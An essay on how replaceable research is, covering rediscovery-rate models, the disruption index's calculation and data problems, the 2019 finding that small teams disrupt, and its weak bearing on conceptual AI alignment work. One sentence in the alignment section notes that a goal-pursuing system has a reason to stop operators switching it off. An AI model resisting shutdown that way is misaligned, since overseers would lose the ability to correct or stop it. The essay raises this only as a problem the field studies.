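# Disruptive small-team research and how replaceable it is

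## The argument from small teams to hard-to-replace research

The replaceability of research is how soon, and how fully, other people would have produced it if its authors had not. A researcher choosing a project and a funder choosing a team both need to estimate it. Citation studies seem to offer an easy way to do so. They report that small teams tend to write papers that displace earlier work, while large teams tend to write papers that extend it. One might infer that small teams do the research nobody else was about to do. This inference is especially appealing in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, because much of the theory there looks like the product of individuals and very small groups.

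### What a discovery's authors add

Historians have long collected discoveries that two or more people made independently, such as calculus, which both Newton and Leibniz invented. Merton called these "multiples" in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). The opposite is a singleton, a discovery that only one person or team ever makes.

Discoveries made independently by more than one person show why fame is a poor guide to what a discoverer added. *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea*, an essay from the progress studies community, gives the example of oxygen, whose discovery transformed chemistry. Priestley discovered it in 1774, two years after Scheele, so without Scheele the discovery would have come only about two years later. The essay contrasts this with the work of Richard Montague, who brought tools from logic into the study of meaning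 in language. According to the essay, nobody else would have done so for a long time.

So replaceability comes in degrees, and years are the natural unit. *Leading the parade*, written by a researcher wondering about his own work, puts the question as one of how many years a discovery would have been delayed. He guesses that most famous discoveries would have arrived soon anyway, though he knows of no systematic study. His favourite exception is Claude Shannon's information theory. Nyquist and Hartley had laid its foundations about 20 years earlier, and in those 20 years nobody else got far towards the core ideas. (One reader objected that Alan Turing had come close, with a logarithmic unit for the weight of evidence. Single cases tend to go this way.)

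If a contribution is worth b per year once it exists, and someone else would have produced it T years later, its authors added b × T. That is their whole impact only if the replacement would have been just as good. Otherwise, their impact also includes the lasting difference between their version and the replacement. A commenter on *Leading the parade* gives the example of petrol additives. Several substances raise octane, and much brain damage would have been avoided if someone had championed one without lead. People adopt and gain experience with whichever technology arrives first, so an equally good rival may never catch up.

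Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews two cases that suggest how far science can diverge when war or politics keeps scientists from reading each other's work. During the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year. The drift stopped after the war but did not fully reverse. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. But Clancy notes that renewed contact had no obvious large effect on the overall quality of mathematics, which may mean that the most important ideas had either crossed the border or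 arisen on both sides.

### A constant yearly chance of rediscovery

The simplest model of the delay has one parameter, the rediscovery rate h, which is the probability that someone else makes the contribution in a given year if nobody has made it yet. If h is constant, the chance that nobody else has made it after t years is (1 − h)^t, and the expected wait is about 1/h years.

If, for illustration, a missing discovery has a 5% chance of being made each year, the chance that it is still missing after ten years is 0.95^10, or 60%. After 20 years it is 36%, and after 40 years 13%. The expected wait is 20 years, although the chance that the discovery has been made passes 50% after 13 or 14, because a few very long waits pull the average up. Clancy uses the same arithmetic to calculate odds over decades from the share of projects on which a rival publishes first, which he puts at 2–3% a year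 in some academic fields.

The rate depends mostly on how many other people are looking. If n other groups each have an independent yearly chance p of making the discovery, then h = 1 − (1 − p)^n. Ten groups with a 0.5% chance each give roughly the 5% above. With only two of those groups, h drops to 1% and the expected wait rises from 20 years to 100. Merton worried that funders could cause this kind of delay by trying to eliminate "wasteful duplication". He argued that multiples make a discovery look inevitable, but we rarely know how many people were working on the problem without success, and a policy of one grant per problem could make the discovery "anything but inevitable" for some time.

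The model assumes that the rate is constant over time and the same for every idea, and both assumptions are doubtful. The rate may rise as knowledge fills in around a gap, or fall as researchers move on and forget the question; Clancy raises both possibilities and does not choose between them. Rates also differ between ideas. Suppose half of all ideas have a rate of 1% and half a rate of 9%. The average is still 5%, but the share still missing after 20 years is 48% rather than 36%, and the average wait is about 56 years rather than 20. The average rate for a whole literature is therefore of rather little use for judging any one paper in it.

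The evidence is also limited because once a discovery is public, the people best able to make it independently read about it and work on something else. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton even suggested that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", including the ones that look like singletons. The problem exists even if that is not true of all discoveries. If rivals have a year to duplicate a discovery before it appears in print, and they do so at a rate of 5% a year, about 95 discoveries in 100 will look like singletons.

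Multiples are much more informative. In the mixed population above, an idea picked at random has an even chance of being the 9% kind. If someone duplicates it within the year, that chance rises to 90%. If nobody does, it falls only to 48%. So a known duplicate is good evidence that a contribution was replaceable, while the absence of one is very weak evidence that it was not. (Even a duplicate has its limits. Remove Newton and Leibniz remains, but one reader of *Leading the parade* doubted that more than about five people alive at the time could have invented calculus.)

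### Conceptual work in AI alignment

Alignment is difficult partly because people find it hard to write down what they want. Human values are complicated and depend on context, so a small error in the goal designers give a capable enough system could do great harm. A system pursuing almost any goal also has a reason to stop its operators from switching it off, since it cannot reach the goal while off. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists both among the field's core problems. Researchers also do not fully agree on the field's aim. *Position*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, distinguishes three concepts of alignment and points out that a measure that advances one can hinder another.

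Some alignment researchers train and test existing models, while conceptual alignment work defines, names or formalises the problems, mainly by argument or mathematics. adamShimi's *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021) draws roughly this distinction, counting the analysis of deception and power-seeking as conceptual and the experimental testing of such ideas as applied. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* classifies research by how people check it. Research is conceptual in this sense when neither experiments nor formal methods can settle whether it is right and reviewers have to rely on "just thinking about it", so mathematics is grouped with the normal sciences instead. This disagreement matters for judging how replaceable research is, because people can usually tell when they have proved the same theorem but may argue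 for years about whether they described the same danger in different words.

One argument for low replaceability in this field does not involve team size or disruption. adamShimi wrote in 2021 that applied work had far more researchers, publications and prestige than conceptual work, which machine-learning conferences almost never published. With few people looking, n is small, so h is small and the wait is long.

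The argument is weak where it assumes that n stays small, because AI systems can now do research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a plan in which AI agents write the code, run the experiments and design the evaluations for empirical alignment research. Carlsmith is most hopeful about automating research that experiments or formal methods can check, and would use the results to help automate conceptual work afterwards. If automation happens in that order, the rediscovery rate for conceptual ideas might stay low for a while and then climb steeply. If it held at 5% a year for five years and then jumped to 50%, the expected wait would be about six years instead of 20. A concept that seems decades ahead of its time by historical standards might then have saved only a few years, though these could still matter a lot if they are the years in which people build the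 most dangerous systems.

### The three links

The argument from small teams tries to reach the same conclusion by way of citation data:

1. Small teams produce more disruptive work than large teams.
2. Other people duplicate disruptive work less often.
3. Conceptual alignment work is small-team and disruptive, so it is hard to replace.

On the disruption index, a paper is disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing its references, and developmental if they tend to cite both. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans reported in 2019 that small teams score higher on the index. Someone could test this claim using citation patterns without learning anything about what other researchers would have done if those teams hadn't done the work.

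The claim about duplication is the part of the argument that concerns replaceability, and there are reasons for and against it. A paper that breaks with its sources departs from the direction its field was taking, so fewer people were probably working towards the same result. But a paper that displaces its predecessors may have answered a question that everyone could see was important, and such questions attract many researchers. Clancy thinks the discoveries most at risk of never happening are those that turn out to be important but did not look important beforehand. The disruption index cannot distinguish these from discoveries whose importance was obvious in advance, because it uses only citations made after publication.

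Mathematics and theoretical computer science, the fields whose methods most resemble conceptual alignment work, supply some examples that fit this argument poorly. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) collects cases in which people made the same discovery at roughly the same time. One is the NP-completeness of satisfiability, the result that a certain puzzle in logic is as hard as any problem in a very large class. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin discovered it independently and each published it alone, and it helped to found a field.

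Even a solid pattern across science as a whole would be an average, and alignment could be an exception. Team size also counts only the people who wrote a paper, while h depends on everyone else. A lone author in a crowded field may have fifty competitors, and a collaboration of 500 people may own the only instrument that can make the measurement.

### Why two positive correlations may not give a third

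Even if careful studies confirmed that small team size correlates with disruption and that disruption correlates with less duplication, it would not follow that small teams' work is duplicated less.

*When is correlation transitive* gives the proof. Call the three quantities X, Y and Z, scaled to have mean zero and standard deviation one, and let the two known correlations be a (between X and Y) and b (between Y and Z). Split X into a part that follows Y and a remainder U that is uncorrelated with Y, and split Z in the same way with remainder V. The correlation between X and Z is then

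ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) × r,

where r is the correlation between the two remainders. Nothing in a or b restricts r, which can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. If a and b are both 0.3, which is quite strong by the standards of social science, the formula becomes 0.09 + 0.91r, and the third correlation can lie anywhere from −0.82 to 1.

Two positive correlations guarantee a positive third only if their squares sum to more than 1, as R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* also states. If the two are equal, each must exceed about 0.71. Below that threshold, the third correlation can be negative even in ordinary data. Significance's *Correlation and causation explained* gives an example from the New York Yankees' 2000 season, in which players' triples correlated with their base hits at 0.526 and base hits with home runs at 0.293, but triples correlated with home runs at −0.096.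 Without one unusual player, the last correlation was 0.067.

The argument from small teams still has some value. If the remainders are unrelated, r is zero and the third correlation is ab, so two links of 0.3 give a third of 0.09. That is a weak positive correlation, and an r of only about −0.1 would cancel it. The value of r might be that low because small teams tend to take on projects that need little money or equipment, which many other people could also have done. The citation evidence for the first two links would not show whether this effect is real.

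Combining results from separate studies adds a further complication. In *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, Safer and Watson (2008) calculate how strong two correlations must be to guarantee a given level of the third, and what this implies for variables investigated in different studies. The guarantee assumes that all three correlations describe one population. If the correlation between team size and disruption comes from one set of papers and the correlation between disruption and duplication comes from another, even the range of −0.82 to 1 is not guaranteed for the correlation between team size and duplication. The direct test would compare how often small-team and large-team papers from the same field had an independent duplicate.

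## How the disruption index is calculated and what it measures

The disruption index began as a way to score patents. Researchers had long counted how many later patents cite an invention, but an invention that made older technology obsolete can have the same count as one that made it more valuable. In *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change*, Funk and Owen-Smith (2017) proposed looking at what else the later patents cite.

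Columbia University's patent on inserting foreign genes into cells, one of the founding inventions of biotechnology, scored 0.95 on the disruption index, which runs from −1 to 1. By 2010, 339 later patents had cited it, and only one of those also cited any of the older patents it built on. Monsanto's patent on a soybean that tolerates the company's own weedkiller scored −0.85. It had 150 citations by then, all from patents that also cited at least one of its predecessors. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) applied the same index to scientific papers and software.

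### The formula

The paper being scored is the focal paper. The calculation uses three counts of later papers:

- N_i is the number that cite the focal paper but none of its references.
- N_j is the number that cite the focal paper and at least one of its references.
- N_k is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the focal paper.

The disruption index is then

D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k).

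Suppose 60 later papers cite the focal paper but not its references, 20 cite both, and 120 cite only the references. D is then (60 − 20) / 200 = 0.2. Pasin and Sixt (2023), in *Dimensions*, describe the same calculation as an average. Each of the 200 papers scores +1 if it cites the focal paper but not its references, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the references, and D is the mean score.

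The formula is quite sensitive to what the focal paper's authors cite. If they add a reference to a standard statistical method that 10,000 otherwise unrelated papers also cite, N_k rises from 120 to 10,120 and D falls from 0.2 to 0.004, although nobody's view of the paper has changed. Leibel, Tekles and colleagues, in *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?*, point out that authors could exploit this by leaving out important sources. Long reference lists also tend to lower D, because a later paper that cites the focal paper counts fully towards N_j if the two share just one reference.

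### Displacing one predecessor

The most useful account of what D measures comes from rearranging the formula. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, write it as

D = d / (1 + R), where d = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j) and R = N_k / (N_i + N_j).

Here d is a local displacement score, calculated only from the papers that cite the focal paper. It is positive if most of them don't cite the focal paper's references. R is a burden term, equal to the number of papers that cite the references but not the focal paper, divided by the number that cite the focal paper. In the example, d is 40/80 = 0.5 and R is 120/80 = 1.5, so D is 0.5/2.5 = 0.2, as before.

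So far this is exact. The next step is an approximation, which rests on how unequally citations fall across a reference list. In a random sample of 1,000 papers, Lin and colleagues found that the most-cited reference received on average 40% of all the citations that went to the references. The total is therefore about 2.5 times the citations of that single reference, and the burden depends mainly on how its citation count compares with the focal paper's. They call this ratio b and shorten the formula to D ≈ d / (1 + b). (The shortened version drops the factor of 2.5, so it can overstate D by up to that much. It's fine for understanding the index and poor for computing it.)

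On this reading, a paper gets a high D by displacing its best-known predecessor. Later papers must cite it without citing its references, and it must attract more attention than the most prominent of those references. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the double helix is the standard example. Its most-cited reference was Pauling and Corey's paper from the same year, which proposed a triple helix. That structure was wrong, so later biologists had little reason to cite the paper. Lin and colleagues give Watson and Crick's paper a D of 0.96. The 2001 draft of the human genome was also a landmark, but it extended what biologists knew about DNA rather than replacing it, and it scores −0.017.

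"One predecessor" is a simplification, since a reference with 40% of the citations leaves 60% for the others. Lin and colleagues also offer evidence that disruptive papers compete with their most-cited reference over the same question. Among 49,077 highly cited papers with D above 0.2, 52% shared a field with that reference, compared with 1.4% if fields were matched at random. The random baseline makes this evidence look stronger than it is, because papers mostly cite work in their own field, so ordinary papers would also far exceed 1.4%. A comparison with low-D papers would be more informative.

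The formula for D does not include originality. A paper can score high by correctly answering a question everyone was already working on, and a paper that opens a new question can score low if its readers keep citing its sources. In *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) found a negative correlation, across 49 million works, between D and a measure of how unusual a paper's combination of sources is. They also compared the early and published versions of 3,382 papers. Revision tended to add references from other fields and to lower D, though the main idea presumably stayed much the same. However, Leibel and colleagues review studies in which D rose with experts' ratings of novelty, so how D relates to originality in practice is unsettled.

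If the disruption index measures how far a paper displaces earlier work, that also strengthens the worry that disruptive papers answer questions many researchers already work on, because the answers they replace tend to be prominent.

### Why the scores are hard to use

Almost all scores are close to zero. Lin and colleagues put b at 119 for the median paper, which means its most-cited reference has 119 times as many citations as the paper itself. This burden shrinks the displacement to about a hundredth. Even Nobel Prize-winning papers average only 0.10, which places them in the top 2%. Wu and colleagues found that review articles average −0.0009 and the original research they review averages 0.0008, a gap of less than 0.002 that spans about 30 percentiles. Researchers therefore often report percentiles, but a big difference in percentile may correspond to only a handful of citations.

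A high score does not guarantee influence. Lin and colleagues write that a highly positive D means a paper is well recognised in its field and beyond, but this holds only if the paper's references are also well known, because D is a ratio. If three papers cite an obscure article without its equally obscure reference, and a fourth cites only the reference, D is 3/4 = 0.75. That is slightly above the 0.71 that Lin and colleagues report for Turing's 1937 paper on computable numbers. Ashouri, Hajikhani and colleagues (2026) make the same objection about patents in *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* and propose a score that also requires impact and novelty.

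D also changes with the citation window, the number of years after publication during which citations count. Bornmann and Tekles (2019) showed this for several example papers in *Disruption index depends on length of citation window*, soon after researchers began applying the index to science. The score of Google's PageRank patent also changed over time. It was 0.16 after five years, when most of the relevant new patents had cited its predecessors but not PageRank itself. Later patents cited it more, and by 2010 the score was 0.37.

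Lin and colleagues think D may need ten years or more to settle, especially for disruptive papers, which tend to win recognition slowly. However, *Dynamic disruption index* (2025) reports that 60–80% of highly disruptive and highly developmental papers can be identified within five years. Scores also settle one to three years sooner for papers with at least 30 references. A five-year score is therefore a reasonable way to find many of the papers at either extreme, but it ranks other papers poorly.

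Published scores for the same paper can differ widely because they depend on the citation window and the database. The score of 0.96 for Watson and Crick's paper is based on citations over many decades. For a five-year window, Pasin and Sixt list 0.52 from an earlier study, 0.60 from their own database of all publications, and 0.63 when they restrict that database to biomedical work. All four scores are very high for this index, so the paper counts as highly disruptive in each case. A typical paper scores so close to zero that much smaller differences would be enough to change the sign of its score.

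### Missing references

The worst errors occur when a database fails to record a paper's references. If it lists none, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so N_j and N_k are both zero. D is then N_i/N_i, so a paper with even one citation gets the maximum score of 1.

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) showed how often papers score as highly disruptive because their references are missing from the database. It re-examined a 2023 report by Park, Leahey and Funk, whose claim that science has become less disruptive since 1945 made the index widely debated. In SciSciNet, an open database of about 40 million papers, 8.9 million had a score of exactly 1, the maximum, and 97% of those had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues checked 100 of these papers at random and found that 93 did cite earlier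 work. Because such gaps are more common in older records, the researchers attribute the reported decline to improving data.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that the decline persists without these papers and that their critics chose a bad database. They found editorials, obituaries and Dr. Seuss books listed as papers in it. Perfect scores make up 23.1% of its entries, compared with 4.3% in Web of Science, the commercial database they had used. Web of Science held 48 of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked, and it had proper references for 45 of them. Whoever is right about the decline, both sides' figures show that the number of apparently revolutionary papers depends heavily on which database is used.

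Filtering helps a lot. When Pasin and Sixt scored 79 million publications of all kinds, a paper needed the maximum score of 1.00 to reach the top 5%. When they kept only journal articles with at least ten references, 0.03 was enough. But filtering also removes some real cases, because a few foundational papers cite nothing. Park and colleagues name Gabor's paper on the invention of holography and the paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum entanglement. Empty reference lists also affect the original evidence for the index. Two of the illustrative patents that Funk and Owen-Smith selected scored exactly 1.00: the scanning tunnelling microscope and the polymerase chain reaction (a method for copying DNA). Both list no predecessors, and any such patent scores 1.00 if it is cited at least once.

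Partial gaps are harder to notice. If the database in the worked example were missing the one reference responsible for 15 of the 20 joint citations and 100 of the 120 citations to references alone, the 15 papers would seem to cite only the focal paper, and the 100 would drop out of the calculation. D would rise from 0.2 to (75 − 5) / 100 = 0.7. Such gaps are unevenly spread across fields. Leibel and colleagues cite an estimate that Web of Science covers 87% of Norwegian research output in the health sciences and 23% in the humanities.

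### Comparison with scientists' judgements

The main evidence that D tracks what scientists would recognise as disruption is a small survey done for the 2019 paper. Wu and colleagues asked 20 scholars from a range of fields, at ten research institutions in five countries, to name disruptive and developmental papers. They gave the scholars definitions (disruptive papers were "punctuated advances beyond previous theory, methods, or findings") and an example of each kind. The scholars named 104 disruptive papers, with an average D of 0.215, and 86 developmental ones, with an average of −0.011.

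Lin and colleagues report that D separates the two groups with an area under the curve of 0.83, meaning that a randomly chosen disruptive nominee has a higher D than a randomly chosen developmental one 83% of the time. They also report that every nomination for the most disruptive paper agreed with the index, as did all but six nominations for the most developmental one. Those counts presumably cover only the respondents' top choices, since so few errors across all 190 papers would imply an area of at least 0.93.

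An accuracy of 83% is good, but the test was fairly easy. The respondents chose the papers themselves, so they picked clear and famous cases, such as Watson and Crick or Lorenz's 1963 paper on chaos. The two examples they had seen also had very different D scores, 0.86 and −0.58. The survey supports the claim that D can distinguish famous papers that broke with earlier work from famous papers that extended it, but it gives much less reason to trust D on the millions of ordinary papers that make up most citation datasets.

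Leibel and colleagues ran a test closer to that use. They used a 2022 survey sent to 1,250 researchers at Norwegian institutions, 592 of whom replied. Respondents rated three of their own papers from 2015 to 2018 (one highly cited, one moderately cited and one little cited) and said whether each was "groundbreaking". After removing reviews, uncited papers and papers with fewer than ten usable references, the team had 1,214 papers by 459 authors, who considered 27% of them groundbreaking.

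Some researchers rate their own work more generously than others, so the analysis compared papers by the same author. It also adjusted for publication year, discipline, type of contribution and number of references. The papers researchers considered groundbreaking had slightly but significantly lower D scores than their other papers, though they should have scored higher if D captured what the researchers meant by groundbreaking. A variant that counts a joint citation only when the later paper shares at least five references with the focal paper did a little better, but its association with the self-assessments was small and not statistically significant. Both versions did worse when the team kept only the papers with the most complete data, so missing references probably don't explain the poor results.

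Other explanations are possible. Authors may judge their own work badly, the survey left "groundbreaking" undefined, and the scores used a five-year window, which may be too short for papers whose influence builds slowly. Half of the papers scored between −0.005 and 0, so there was little variation. A paper can also be groundbreaking without displacing earlier work. Leibel and colleagues cite a classification of 335 articles honoured in *Science* magazine's "Breakthrough of the Year" feature, in which only 11% challenged the existing literature.

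These two results are compatible. D seems able to pick out famous cases of displacement but of little help in identifying which ordinary papers their authors would call important advances. Earlier validation studies, which used prizes, editors' choices and peer ratings, had conflicting results, sometimes even on the direction of the relationship. Leibel and colleagues advise against using the index to evaluate research for now, which seems right. Averages over millions of papers can be reliable despite a lot of noise, but only if the errors are unrelated to whatever the study compares, such as team size.

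### Rivals do not enter the formula

All three counts come from later papers, so even a perfectly measured D would not indicate whether anyone else was about to make the discovery. The double helix paper has one of the highest scores of any famous paper, but the discovery was a close race. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, note that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling also rejected Pauling and Corey's model in 1953 and, on their account, arrived at the double helix independently. They also cite Turing's paper, because Alonzo Church had reached an equivalent result a year earlier by a different method.

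The opposite error is just as possible, because a paper that nobody else would have written for 50 years will have a D near zero, or below it, if most papers that cite it also cite the work it builds on. The rediscovery rate depends on the number of rival groups and their chances of success, which affect N_i, N_j and N_k only through what those groups publish. A rival's paper can lower the first paper's score if later papers cite the two together.

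## The 2019 finding that small teams disrupt and large teams develop

The claim that small teams do more disruptive research rests mainly on one 2019 study. Wu and colleagues analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects and found that larger teams produced less disruptive work in all three categories. The Scientist lists the sources as 42 million papers from Web of Science (1954–2014), 5 million US patents (1976–2014) and 16 million projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code (2011–2014).

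The scores are based on fewer works than those totals suggest. In the study's preprint, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) left out uncited works, which removed about a third of the papers. For patents, they counted only citations supplied by applicants, which the records identify from 2002 onwards, leaving about 1.3 million patents. For software, they treated one project as citing another if one of its main programmers had copied the other's code while working on it. Only 26,900 projects had such links, and 69% of the projects they scored had the maximum score of 1. The evidence from papers is therefore much stronger than the evidence from software.

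The patent result also depends on whose citations are counted. Patent examiners add their own citations to the applicants'. The preprint compares the two kinds only for 2009, when disruption rose with team size if the researchers used examiners' citations. They set these citations aside because examiners tend to list technology that an invention competes with, while applicants list technology it builds on. That choice is reasonable for measuring an invention's effect on the technology it builds on.

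### The fall in disruption

In the preprint, disruption falls by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software as teams grow from one member to 50. The graphs behind these figures plot percentiles, so the falls are best read as changes in rank, and a large change in rank may reflect only a tiny change in score. The decline is already visible between one and ten authors, which covers 98% of ordinary research papers in the preprint's data.

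In the published study, solo authors were 72% more likely than teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% for disruption, according to Physics World's *Avoid large groups to be a disruptive scientist*. In the preprint, the two groups were equally likely to write a paper in the top 5% for citations. Teams of ten were 50% more likely to write a highly cited paper, but these papers were rarely among the most disruptive.

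The 72% is a relative difference between two small probabilities. If 4% of papers from teams of five reach the top 5% for disruption, then about 7% of solo papers do. The preprint's version of this comparison also combines papers from all fields and six decades. Over that time, the share of papers with three authors or fewer fell from 91% to 37%, and average disruption also fell. Some of the solo authors' advantage may therefore come from having published earlier. The preprint finds that average disruption declines with team size within each period, but it doesn't report the 72% figure separately by period.

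The average decline held up in many checks. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, list 13 variables that the published study had examined, including field, journal, topic, publication year and self-citation. They also attribute a contrary result by other researchers to a citation window of only five years. In the preprint, the decline was steeper among highly cited papers, and it appeared in 91% of journals with more than 3,000 articles. *SciSciNet*, which describes a database that Dashun Wang helped create, reports the same pattern in 48.6 million publications. Reference-list length is not among the 13 variables, and researchers now dispute whether it explains the result. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that it largely does, while Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently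 Develop Science*, argue that it does not.

### The same authors in different teams

People who like working alone may also like unusual problems, in which case small teams would score higher on disruption even if team size had no effect. To test this, Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same author across team sizes. In the preprint, they averaged each person's disruption scores at each team size for 88,863 researchers with Google Scholar profiles, covering about 2 million papers.

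They then fitted one line comparing all researchers with one another, and found that D fell by 0.00027 with each extra team member. A second line, comparing each researcher's scores and team sizes with that person's own averages, showed a drop of 0.00018, two-thirds as large. Someone who always works alone affects only the first number, because their team size never varies. When the researchers added 100 variables describing the content of each paper's title and abstract, the same-author drop barely changed, at 0.00017. The published study repeated the exercise with 38 million authors. Wu and colleagues write in the abstract that most of the effect occurs as people move between smaller and larger teams, though they don't repeat the two-thirds figure there.

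This comparison controls for anything about a researcher that stays the same, such as training, ability or a lasting taste for odd questions, but not for differences between that person's projects. For example, a physicist might write a theoretical note alone and then run an experiment with 30 colleagues, and the note could be more disruptive because of the kind of work it is. The variables for titles and abstracts capture broad topics but, according to the preprint, may miss detailed differences between projects.

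Changes over time also complicate the comparison of papers by the same author. Average team size rose from 2 to 5.5 between 1954 and 2014 while average disruption fell, so a researcher's later papers would tend to have more authors and lower scores even if neither affected the other. The preprint's same-author equations have no term for publication year. The published study did control for year, according to the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, so these trends may affect its results less.

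Mirta Galesic of the Santa Fe Institute suggested to The Conversation that team size may simply reflect how old an idea is. A new idea starts with a few people, and if it survives their scrutiny, it attracts money and more researchers. The same person could write a disruptive paper with one colleague and, ten years later, a developmental paper on the same idea with twelve.

A funder who splits a large group into small ones to get more disruptive work will succeed only if team size itself affects disruption. Someone who only wants to guess whether an existing paper is disruptive can use the correlation whatever its cause, provided that it is strong enough.

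### Older sources and later recognition

Wu and colleagues attribute this difference to where teams look for ideas. In the preprint, they measured the average age of each paper's references and how many citations those references had. Small teams cited older and less popular work. The curve they fitted to papers from 2010 implies that a ten-person team's references are only about 15% younger than a solo author's. The difference in popularity is larger. Among five-year-old references, their formula implies that those chosen by ten-person teams had roughly twice as many citations as those chosen by solo authors.

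Small-team papers also tend to win recognition later. In the preprint, Wu and colleagues measure this with a "sleeping beauty" index, which is high for papers that go almost uncited for years and then attract a burst of citations. Papers with one or two authors scored four times as high on average as papers with ten. The published abstract says that small teams' contributions succeed later "if at all", so many presumably never do. In the preprint, Wu and colleagues attribute large teams' quick citations to the number of other researchers already working on the same ideas.

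The authors have offered several reasons for this difference. James Evans told Physics World that small teams cannot compete with large ones at building on earlier work, so they have more to gain from trying something else. He also told The Conversation that large groups have to find common ground, which with many people is "yesterday's hits". His example is the detection of gravitational waves, which was reported in a paper with more than 1,000 authors and tested a prediction Einstein alone had made a century earlier. In *Small Teams Think Deep*, Lingfei Wu suggests that small and large teams probably differ in their appetite for risk. These explanations of the teams' motives are plausible, but the study used only data on publications and citations.

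The preprint also describes a "ripple effect", in which large teams take up small teams' ideas. Wu and colleagues selected 2,640 papers by three authors or fewer that had become famous after a long delay, and found that the share of citations coming from larger teams rose steadily over time. But larger teams were writing a growing share of all papers, so their share of citations would have risen somewhat anyway.

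The findings about sources also give the disruption result limited extra support, because the two are partly the same fact. A paper that cites obscure work has less to overshadow, and fewer later papers will cite it together with one of its sources. Wu writes in *Small Teams Think Deep* that once the team thought of disruption as one paper eclipsing another, they could predict that small teams must be citing older and less visible work. The same connection means that a preference for obscure sources could raise small teams' scores even if their ideas were no more original. The preprint partly addresses this by showing that disruption still fell with team size when the researchers ignored papers that cite only the references (the count N_k). This removes the main way popular references bring scores closer to zero, but later papers are still more likely to cite a popular reference alongside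 the focal paper, which lowers the focal paper's score.

### Why this could mean fewer competitors

The search pattern is the study's most direct evidence on replaceability. If a team starts from a paper that few people have read recently, few other groups are likely to be pursuing the same idea, so its rediscovery rate should be low. Late recognition also suggests a low rediscovery rate, because if many researchers had been close to the same result, they would probably have cited it soon after it appeared.

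The age of the sources is a further reason. An idea that rests on a 20-year-old paper may have been available for 20 years without anyone using it. Suppose again that half of all ideas have a rediscovery rate of 1% a year and half a rate of 9%. If an idea has gone unused for 20 years, the chance that it has the 1% rate rises from 50% to 84%, and its expected rate falls from 5% to about 2.3%.

All of this is inference. Wu and colleagues did not count rival groups or look for independent duplicates, so their study did not test whether small teams have fewer competitors. A paper can cite mostly old work but depend on one result from last year, and its idea was not available before that result. The average age of its references would not reveal this. Late recognition is ambiguous too, because a paper may go uncited when nobody has noticed it, and other researchers may then unknowingly make the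 same discovery. A small team may also be working on a visible problem that many others are trying to solve.

### Computing and funded research

Two of the study's results limit how far it can support claims about AI alignment. In the preprint, the decline in disruption held in about 90% of disciplines. The only consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly in conference proceedings. The data covered only journal articles, so most of the important work in these fields was missing, both as papers to score and as references, and missing references can distort D badly.

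So the exception probably reflects a lack of evidence, rather than showing that small computing teams are no more disruptive. The data for artificial intelligence were especially uninformative because fewer than 1% of its articles had more than six authors. The GitHub result comes from computing, but copying code is a poor proxy for adopting an idea, and the sample was small. SciSciNet includes conference papers, but its reproduction of the pattern pools all fields, so it does not show whether the pattern holds in computing. Alignment research is close to computing in subject and publishing habits, so the study offers little direct support for applying its main finding to alignment research.

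More surprisingly, small funded teams are "indistinguishable" from large teams in their tendency to develop earlier work, according to the preprint's main text. The supplement goes further, describing them as less disruptive than large teams with the same funders and much less disruptive than unfunded teams. Wu and colleagues compared 2.7 million papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding with 2.2 million unfunded papers from the same journals and years. The funders included the US National Science Foundation and its Chinese counterpart, along with European, German and Japanese agencies.

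The preprint suggests that reviewers may prefer safe proposals, that applicants may write safe proposals because they expect this preference, or that a team may feel bound to carry out the plan it was funded for. *Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition* (Yu, Rahwan and Jia, 2025) reports a compatible pattern. Papers that drew on sources that did not cite one another, a trait of disruptive papers, were less likely to have funding from two large US agencies.

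The funding result relies on a short citation window. The data ended in 2014, so the funded papers had between two and six years to attract citations. That is too soon to judge small teams' work if, as the study suggests, it takes a decade or more to win recognition. But the unfunded papers had no more time and still scored higher, so the short window cannot easily explain the whole difference. Funders should at least not assume that paying for small teams will produce the kind of work that unfunded small teams have produced.

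### The size of the effect

By the same-author estimate of 0.00018 per team member, going from one author to ten lowers D by about 0.0016. Papers that scholars nominated as disruptive scored on average about 0.23 higher than papers they nominated as developmental, so the drop is less than 1% of the difference between those groups.

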